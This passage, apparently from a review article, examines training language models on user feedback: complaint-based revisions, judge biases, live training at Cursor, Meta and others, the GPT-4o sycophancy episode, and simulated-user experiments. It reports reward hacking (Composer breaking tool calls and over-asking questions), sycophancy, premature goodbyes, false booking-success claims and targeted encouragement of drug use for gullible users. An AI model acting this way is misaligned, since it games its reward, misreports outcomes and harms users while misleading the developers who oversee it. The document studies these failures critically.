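To test this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only the one made with the user's complaint was correct. Gemini chose the correct revision in 87.7% of cases where it had fixed the same error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint. A model therefore tends to be worse at judging corrections of errors that it can't fix unaided.

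Judges also seem to prefer polished answers. Revisions made without a complaint contained more style changes and fewer corrections of substance than those made with one. When Gemini revised an answer without the complaint and then revised it again with the complaint, the judge preferred the result to the single revision by 51% to 38%. But it preferred an answer revised twice without any complaint by 57% to 29%.

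### How well the reply answers the criticism

The planted errors provide the stronger half of the evidence. People checked 64 of the flawed answers and agreed that 92% were wrong. Human annotators also largely agreed with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the error (kappa of 0.81). The judge's poor record on Gemini's revisions is therefore a real weakness.

However, the judge could detect a planted error when the two answers were otherwise almost identical. It chose the original answer over the copy containing the error 97% to 99% of the time, but often missed the error among many other changes. This also counts against Don-Yehiya and colleagues' suggestion that feedback provides information the models' weights lack, since o3 had originally given the right answer where the errors were planted.

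The evidence from real complaints is much weaker. Nobody knew what was wrong with those answers, so the researchers measured whether the revision addressed the complaint, which they call an approximation. This measure favours the reviser that saw the complaint. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, a revision that agrees with the user counts as a success. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on these complaints, with a kappa of 0.24 on 63 examples.

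The judge's preferences for Gemini's revisions hardly depended on those verdicts. It preferred the informed revision in 32.5% of all pairs, and in 34.0% of the pairs where, according to the verdicts, only that revision had solved the problem. Either the judge failed to recognize which answer had solved the problem, or the verdicts didn't identify the better answer. With a kappa of 0.24, the second possibility is hard to dismiss, so the 34% can't be used to work out how often the judge was wrong.

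The bias also explains only part of Liu and colleagues' results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge compared the revisions without the complaint, a setup that corresponds to the 19% on LMSYS. Liu and colleagues' scorer had the complaint when it produced the 48%. The information a judge receives can matter more than the choice of judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three language models that checked claims with and without the source documents. Their accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The cheapest judge with the sources beat the most expensive one without them.

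Showing the complaint to the judge is therefore an obvious remedy, but then the judge may reward obedience to a mistaken user.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't test discarding the failed answer and starting again, which had done well in the earlier study. A model that starts again never sees the planted error, so it has nothing to fix. Their experiment shows that a complaint helps a model repair an answer, which matters to the user, but a developer who only wants good training examples doesn't have to repair the old answer. They also trained no model, so they expect, but haven't shown, that the repairs would make good training data.

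### Complaints that apply to one person

Before testing real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed those that would not improve the answer for other people with the same question. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The complaint is clear and valid, but a model that learned from it as a general correction might start leaving cheese out of pasta recipes for everyone.

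Gemini 3 Flash classified only 47.9% of the complaints as ones that should apply to every user. A person who reviewed 165 of its classifications agreed with 86% of them. If that figure of 47.9% is about right, more than half of the complaints are personal or otherwise unsuitable for a developer to train on. Liu and colleagues did not filter out such complaints, which might help explain their WildBench results.

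The filter also removes much of the information that only users can provide. A developer could use an expert or a better model to find a factual error, but could learn that a particular user is vegan only from that user. Complaints that apply to everyone are the safest to train on, but developers also have the most substitutes for them.

The experiments in *RLVF* (2024) used 100 pieces of feedback that applied only in certain situations. Models trained on them with existing methods also followed the feedback where it was irrelevant. A method designed to limit this greatly reduced it, but the models followed the feedback slightly less well where it did apply.

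Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, sort the parts of each reply by how they relate to the original request. A "fix" is something every valid answer needed, such as a cooking time under 30 minutes when the user had asked for one. A refinement, such as making the dish vegan, is compatible with the request but optional. The rest, including new requests and unclear remarks, gives the model nothing reliable to learn. Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the parts of WildChat replies as fixes, 42.9% as refinements and 37.7% as unusable.

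They then trained Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, using hindsight self-distillation for the fixes. In the full system, a second component classified each finished answer by whether a refinement was appropriate. The scores are percentages on two of the benchmarks Kleine Buening and colleagues used.

| What the system learned | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.9 | 63.8 |
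| Fixes only | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Fixes and refinements, both as default behaviour | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Fixes as default behaviour, refinements case by case | 69.7 | 66.4 |

Handling refinements case by case worked best, though the full system also had a second chance to improve its answers. Training the model to treat refinements as default behaviour did about as well as discarding them. This suggests that training on personal complaints in this way wastes much of their potential but does no obvious damage, so they may not be the main reason for Liu and colleagues' losses on WildBench. But neither benchmark directly tests for unwanted habits, such as defaulting to vegan pasta.

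Li and colleagues also compared real replies with those of simulated users. An automatic annotator checked for feedback that was relevant, specific, supported by the answer and possible to act on. It found such feedback in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones, so tests with simulated complaints, including the one with planted errors, probably overstate how much real complaints would help.

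### Results that a program can check

Some researchers have avoided the argument about judges by using tasks with a checkable outcome. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) used GPT-5-nano to write two comments on each of a model's answers, one in the style of a professional reviewer and one in the casual style of a user. Training with the professional comments raised accuracy on a set of maths tests from 27.0% to 35.3%. Training with the casual ones raised it to 32.8%, about 70% of that gain. But GPT-5-nano wrote both comments at the same time, so the casual ones probably reflected as good an understanding of the mathematics as the professional ones.

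The accuracy of a complaint may matter more than its style. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to requests with fixed constraints. The first answers met 84% of the constraints. Telling the model only to revise raised the figure to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failures raised it to 90%, only three points more. When the model instead received reports from a judge that had not seen the request, the figure fell to 70%. Most users know what they asked for, so their complaints should be better than that judge's, but a user who misunderstands a correct answer could do similar harm.

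Misread reactions can also do harm over repeated rounds of training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) shop for simulated users in an online store. Each night the model trained on the attempts that a separate program had labeled successful. When the labels were based on the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

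When the program had to infer success from users' reactions, the results depended on how it treated politeness. One version wrongly counted polite remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" as praise, and three of its five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, apparently because there were too few clear verdicts to learn from.

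In a second test, customers asked an agent to change bookings or orders but couldn't see whether it had done so. In 80% of the examples the program accepted, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. The users were simulated, and the shopping model mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of giving up, so the exact numbers won't apply to large assistants. But misleading thanks should be a problem wherever users can't check the result.

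### An experiment that would decide it

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that automatic scorers shown only the original request often prefer answers that a model wrote without seeing the user's complaint. Both also think raw complaints are a mixture that needs sorting. They disagree about whether the scorers' preference is a mistake, and more comparisons by the same kind of scorer can't settle that.

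Jin and colleagues came closest to a decisive test by training on rewrites made with and without the complaint. The complaint helped mainly when the judge had the user's history. On AlpacaEval, it raised scores by 7.5 points before the adjustment for length and by 0.5 after it, so most of that apparent benefit probably came from longer answers. Their control, like Liu and colleagues', included neither the complaint nor the failed answer, and language models judged the results.

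A better experiment would use only complaints that apply to everyone and train four copies of the same model on answers to the same requests:

| Training answers | Writer sees the failed answer | Writer sees a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer | No | No |
| Plain revision | Yes | No |
| Informed revision | Yes | The user's own |
| Mismatched revision | Yes | Another user's |

If the informed copy did better than the plain and mismatched ones on new requests, the content of complaints would be improving the model. If it also beat the copy trained on fresh answers, developers would have a reason to use that content instead of asking a better model again. Programs could check the answers on code and mathematics, but people would have to compare the rest without knowing which copy wrote them.

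Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare answers on a small scale, but found it too difficult because the answers were long and the annotators didn't know all the subjects. The people who made the requests would be better judges, since they know what they wanted and can find out whether the answer worked. Users in public logs can no longer be asked, so the experiment needs a product that people are still using.

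## Training on live users of a product

A company with a live product can train a model on users' reactions, give the new version to some users, and check whether they react better than everyone else. Researchers who only have public logs can't do this. Several companies have described doing it, but they report on their own products and choose which numbers to publish, so nearly all of the results are company claims.

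### The loop, and why it has to be fast

The systems follow roughly the same steps. The company serves one version of the model and logs what users do with its output. A program converts the log into rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The company then runs automatic tests to catch obvious damage. Many companies also run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and others keep the old one. If the new version passes, the company releases it and starts the next round with users' reactions to it.

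The most direct way to learn from the rewards is a policy gradient. Let s be the situation, a the model's output and r the reward. The update is the average of

r(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s),

where the second factor is the change to the model's weights that most quickly makes output a more probable. A negative reward reverses the change.

The formula is correct only with on-policy data, meaning data generated by the current version of the model. After one update, the logged data comes from a slightly different model, and the error grows with every further update. A company can reweight the old data, because it knows what probabilities the earlier version assigned to its outputs, but the estimates get noisier as the two versions differ more.

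Training on old data can also push a good change too far. Suppose the log shows that users prefer shorter answers than the model usually gives. Training repeatedly on that log would keep shortening the answers, and the company would have to show them to users to find out that they had become too short.

Meta tested whether more recent conversations are better training data for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the first copy did 10.6% better on engagement depth (how much people used the characters if they used them at all) and 1.6% better on engagement breadth (how regularly people used them). Both copies wrote their own new replies during training, so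 the advantage came from replying to more recent conversations.

Meta's reward models went out of date just as quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to late September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in its newest batch of data, but only 57.2% of those collected by mid-October.

The Chinese video company Kuaishou ran a similar test on its recommender, which is a generative model but not a chatbot. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), training on reactions to an older system's recommendations cut the number of videos people watched by 0.9% and their comments by 5.0%. When the training data included reactions to the new model's own recommendations, views rose by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%. Total watch time rose in both cases, but more with the older system's data (1.05% against 0.65%).

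### Cursor Tab: learning when to suggest nothing

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next change and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trains Tab's model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours.

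Unwanted suggestions distract programmers, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson and colleagues explain this with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for none. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. The model should therefore show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, which has an average reward of 0.15, but not one with a 10% chance, which averages −0.15. The company can set a different threshold t by making the reward 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The model never has to output an estimate of p, because training favours whichever choice has the higher average reward. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated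 and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would again accept about 30, but they would reject 49 instead of 70. Programmers get fewer interruptions, which is useful, but the figures don't show that Tab helps them write more code.

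The log also has no data on whether a user would have accepted a suggestion when Tab showed nothing. Policy gradient methods therefore need the model to choose with some randomness, so that it sometimes makes a suggestion it would usually withhold.

An outside team tried to reproduce the method on an open-source editor plug-in that counted a suggestion as rejected if the user hadn't accepted it within ten seconds. The team didn't have enough users, so it had an LLM judge score the suggestions instead. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10 and overtook a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The software evidently works, but the experiment shows little about learning from users, because a judge that scores every suggestion on a ten-point scale provides much cleaner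 feedback than programmers who either accept a suggestion or don't.

### Cursor Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. It reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete tasks that users give it. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes an additional stage that uses real sessions, because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Each round converts billions of tokens of interactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights and checks the result on a set of coding tests. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

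In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor didn't publish the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error. The delay before a response also fell by 10.3%, and speed alone can make people more satisfied. When the chatbot company Chai Research delayed its chatbot's replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. Some of Composer's improvement may have come from faster responses rather than better code.

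The company also found two reward hacks. The first involved tool calls, which Composer uses to open files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

To see why this worked, suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call removes the example from the data, which is equivalent to a reward of 0, so breaking the call is better whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Tab learns to show nothing for the same reason, but Cursor wanted Tab to hold back. Cursor fixed Composer's reward by counting broken calls as negative examples, so that breaking a call is never better than trying.

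The second hack was harder to recognise because asking a clarifying question is the right response to an ambiguous request. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. The reward didn't penalise asking too many, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it, but didn't publish the new formula.

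### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder for the model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so they will object when the model cheats, and their objections help developers find the flaw it exploited.

In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said that models can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and try tricks there that they don't use in production. Training on real sessions removes that difference. Users will also quickly notice if an agent fails to open their files.

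However, the company's examples only weakly support the claim. Neither hack lowered the reward, though both presumably annoyed users. The engineers found the second hack by tracking how often Composer edited code, which they could also have done in a simulation. Jackson and colleagues also write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That is correct, but when a model hacks the reward, the reward doesn't capture what users want.

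The claim is least convincing for faults that users notice but tolerate. A programmer who does nothing rejects a Tab suggestion but keeps a Composer edit, because the edit is already in the code. If an edit is clumsy but works, and cleaning it up would take more time and effort than the improvement is worth to the user, the user keeps it and the log records an edit that persisted. If the same cleanup were easy enough to be worthwhile, the user would fix the edit and the log would record a failure.

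Rewarding a model for edits that users keep can favour code that is hard to remove. Ten lines in one place are easy to rewrite, but users may keep the same change spread over eight files because nobody wants to untangle it. Nothing Cursor has published shows that Composer learned this, but its figures couldn't rule it out, because the share of edits kept would rise whether the edits were better or just harder to remove. Cursor could check by having programmers who didn't write the request review a random sample of surviving edits.

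Some faults also appear too late to affect this feedback. Cursor says Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. The company expects feedback to become rarer and clearer as agents take on longer tasks and users judge the finished result. It will then be harder to work out which step deserved the reward, because a single run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor raised this problem when it introduced Composer 2.5.

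The OneRec report goes further than Cursor's, claiming that defining rewards from user feedback avoids reward hacking altogether. But OneRec's developers had to correct for an obvious hack before they started. Rewarding raw watch time would favour long videos, so they compared each viewing with the same person's viewings of videos of similar length, and rewarded only the top quarter.

Even then, views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% when the new recommender handled all requests in a test group. The test compared whole systems, so the reward may not have caused the drop. But a reward based on what each viewer watches would not reflect such a drop, because it hurts new video makers rather than viewers.

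Other companies have published less detail. In March 2026, Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* introduced a new model for Fin, a customer-service agent. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained the model with reinforcement learning based on whether customers' problems were resolved, and that Fin resolves 2 million queries a week. Resolution is closer to what customers want than a click is. But customers may stop writing either because their problem is solved or because they gave up, so the reliability of this feedback depends on how Intercom tells these cases apart.

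The Chinese shopping site Taobao trains a model that suggests searches, updating it daily with rewards based on clicks. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that these updates raised the click rate in a ten-day A/B test. Because the rewards were based on clicks, the click rate was the result most likely to improve.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta published a much fuller account of training on a single user signal. Users of its assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained the assistant to write responses likely to receive them.

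Users add a heart to only about 0.1% of messages. The reward model was trained on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, whereas a random million would have contained only about 1,000. If those 100,000 were all different messages, Meta needed about 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million messages to find them. Few companies have that much traffic. Even if users pressed a thumbs button ten times as often, a company would still need 10 million messages to collect as many examples.

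Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. Users whose share of messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. But ten points is a hundred times the average rate, and the most successful model in the study raised the rate by only 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to return, that increase would predict only about 0.02% higher odds. The correlation is a reason to think that hearts express satisfaction, but not that a small increase in hearts will keep users.

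The reward model predicted hearts well. The researchers took ten versions of the assistant that Meta had already tested on users and had the reward model score each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often live users gave hearts. However, none of these versions had been trained to earn hearts, and a reward model is least reliable on answers that a model has learned to give because they score well.

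The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For all three, they weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, both based on annotators' judgments, and varied only the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
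| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is too large to be chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. The intervals for both increases are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but many will have come from the same people.

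Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but percentages of a reward score mean little, since only differences between scores count. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer a typical baseline answer to one of its answers about 56% of the time, which is a real loss but a smaller one than 16% suggests. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

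Safety got worse partly because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a correct one, so the reward model learned to score refusals low. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Both versions trained on hearts still had more violations than the baseline. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

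Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The best-known result is that the aggressive version began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" and sometimes ended conversations that had barely started. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

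But the goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" kept their twofold advantage, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the number of hearts. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that the researchers noticed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Extra cheerfulness is much harder to judge than a strange sign-off, which is easy to spot and remove, because it could be either a reward hack or what users wanted.

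Composer learned to ask too many questions and Meta's assistant learned to ask too few, because their rewards happened to favour those behaviours and didn't measure whether a question was needed. Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, counting hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. This should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not at the start.

### Training for longer conversations

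Companies that sell conversation as entertainment can measure success by how much people talk. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, published an early example. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained small reward models on data from the app. The chatbot's weights didn't change, but it wrote four candidates for each message and the app showed the one with the highest score.

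Using ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the increase in conversation length, while using a reward model ten times as large added about 5. This supports the argument that user feedback is valuable because there is so much of it, at least when the goal is to predict what users will do.

The researchers compared three definitions of a good message in a 30-day test on new users. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

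| A message counted as good if the user | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Didn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The definition that lengthened conversations most had the lowest user retention, so a company that looked only at length would have chosen the wrong reward. The gap between the last two retention figures could be chance, but the first is clearly lower. In other experiments, Irvine and colleagues reported increases in conversation length of up to 70%.

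Data from Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, fit this pattern. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that the 10% of users with the longest sessions returned for fewer sessions. The study didn't assign people to long or short sessions, so it can't show that long conversations drive users away. Some people may have tried the chatbot only once and had a long conversation.

The most detailed recent account comes from Meta's work on AI characters. Between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, the company released eight new versions and tested each for a week. Nie and colleagues report that seven of them increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The main reward came from paid annotators who compared replies from real and test conversations. Users' reactions played a smaller role because the researchers found them noisy even after heavy filtering.

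Version 12 was the exception. In conversations from user traffic, the reward model preferred version 12's replies to those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%. In conversations from internal testing, the figure was 43.7%. Engagement depth fell by 2.9%. This is the overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in the laboratory, but here the decline appeared in real users' behaviour. It also happened with a reward based mainly on annotators' choices, so avoiding user signals doesn't prevent it.

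Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for 60%. The next three versions did better, but one failure in eight releases is weak evidence for an exact limit.

Training on fresh conversations with the latest model can strengthen that model's habits even when they aren't rewarded. The researchers removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the policy imitated the earlier messages in each conversation. Meta now cleans the conversations before using them.

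Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether users would continue a conversation or react with a thumbs-up. In the end they used these predictions only to help choose which of several candidate replies to train on, and not as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. They found four biases that a policy could exploit:

- Users seldom press thumbs-up on a clarifying question and wait for the final answer. An assistant that asks how much time the user has for dinner would earn nothing for the question, even if it led to a better recipe.
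- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict reactions by recognising the use, without judging the reply.
- A user who is already happy may reward a poor reply because of the good ones before it.
- Thumbs-up reactions cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and compliments are common, so the prediction model scores flattery highly.

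This kind of selection is different from the missing reactions that propensity corrections address. Even if every user reacted to every conversation, most would still react at the end. Nie and colleagues connect the last bias to the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from ChatGPT after its GPT-4o update.

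## When users reward answers that harm them

A thumbs-up records that someone approved of an answer when they pressed the button. They may not have known whether the answer was true, and they couldn't know how acting on it would turn out. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant whether chicken that sat out overnight is safe to cook and eat. If it answers yes, they keep their dinner, and 90 of them approve. If it answers no, they throw the chicken away, and only 60 approve. But ten of the people told yes fall ill the next day, after they have voted. The yes answer wins by 90 to 60, although most people would rather lose a meal than take a one-in-ten chance of food poisoning. Everybody voted honestly, so correcting for silence or misclicks wouldn't change the result.

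### Choosing what one doesn't want

Even people who know all the facts sometimes choose things they would rather not have. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

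Their argument is about online platforms, and they assume that the company running the platform only wants to make its users happy. The company can still harm users if it treats what they do as proof of what they want.

In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's preferences count as what the user really wants. The user consumes items one after another. Each item costs W, the value of doing something else instead, and is worth v on average to the reflective self for as long as that self wants more. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. But with probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user takes the next one without deciding to. If these two chances are independent, the averages are

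session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p).

Here 1/(1 − q) is the number of items the user wanted, and p/(1 − p) is the number consumed only on impulse. A chatbot could raise p by ending each answer with a teaser for the next. With v = 2 and W = 1, four invented chatbots compare as follows:

| Chatbot | q | p | Answers per session | Net value to the user |
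|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| With teasers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | +1 |
| With stronger teasers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | −4 |
| Plain, with more to offer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | +10 |

The teasers would win an A/B test because they make sessions 80% longer, but the user loses most of the benefit. With stronger teasers, a user who can foresee the result never opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes quit a platform. Chai Research's chatbot fits the pattern, since the reward that lengthened conversations most did the least to keep users. But sessions are also long in the last row of the table, where the user is better off, so session length alone can't distinguish the two cases.

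The model assumes that what people want on reflection should count over what they want in the moment. That is easy to accept when someone regrets eating potato chips, but harder when someone thinks, on reflection, that they ought to enjoy themselves less.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic than the one before, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several rewards at once, for answers that are, for example, correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

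Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the model, giving the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease.

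The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2 gave a more cautious "early assessment" that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from it.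 The ratings were also solicited, so the incident is only indirect evidence about rewards inferred from copying or from users' replies.

It is easy to see how individually harmless changes could combine. Suppose that a candid answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main reward and loses by 2 points on thumbs. If thumbs have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's lead is

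(1 − w) − 2w = 1 − 3w.

At w = 0.25 the candid answer still leads by 0.25. Now suppose that another change halves its lead on the main reward. Without the thumbs reward, it would still win by 0.5. With both changes, its lead is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 2 = −0.125, and training favours flattery. A company that tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

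The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It measured thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them. The automatic tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch the problem either, so the testers' judgment was the only sign of it. OpenAI has since promised to let such judgments block a release even when the test results are good, and to test for sycophancy before release.

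OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. This suggests a more cautious use of feedback, in which developers use complaints to choose which answers to review, and someone other than the user decides what a better answer would be. In the chicken example, reviewers would look into the 40 complaints about the answer "no," find that it was right, and leave it unchanged. Training would then no longer reward the dangerous answer for being popular. But the dangerous answer drew only ten complaints, so reviewers who relied on complaints would seldom look at it, and the method is less effective at finding bad answers that users like.

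OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy at the time, and the company rewarded models partly for following it. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the document. The company reorganised it that October. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists honesty and care among five guiding values and sets the aim of serving what people value. By that standard, an assistant should warn people about the chicken even if they would rather hear something else. Whether it does still depends on what the training rewards and what the company checks before a release.

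### Simulated users who reward harm

Other rewards restrained GPT-4o, so the incident can't show how far a model would go if it trained on approval alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with simulated users in four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
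|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking help | Good news about a booking, when the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on an action | Conversations in which they did something risky and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

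The researchers used a language model to write 128,000 openings for these conversations, most of which lasted only one or two turns. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Another copy of it played most of the users and rated the answers, and GPT-4o-mini did this for advice on actions. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations using KTO, which needs only a good or bad label on each answer. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

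At the start, the model behaved well except in some of its advice on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation wants encouragement to take drugs, so in a further experiment Williams and colleagues made most of the therapy users independent-minded and had them reward sound advice. Only a small minority, who were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded such encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when these users weren't described as gullible.

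A model can earn the most reward by treating gullible users differently from everyone else. Suppose that 2% of users are gullible and give +1 for encouragement and −1 for sound advice, while the other 98% do the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96. Encouraging the gullible users and giving everyone else sound advice earns the maximum of 1. A company that watched the average rating would see it rise from 0.96 to 1 and have no reason to worry.

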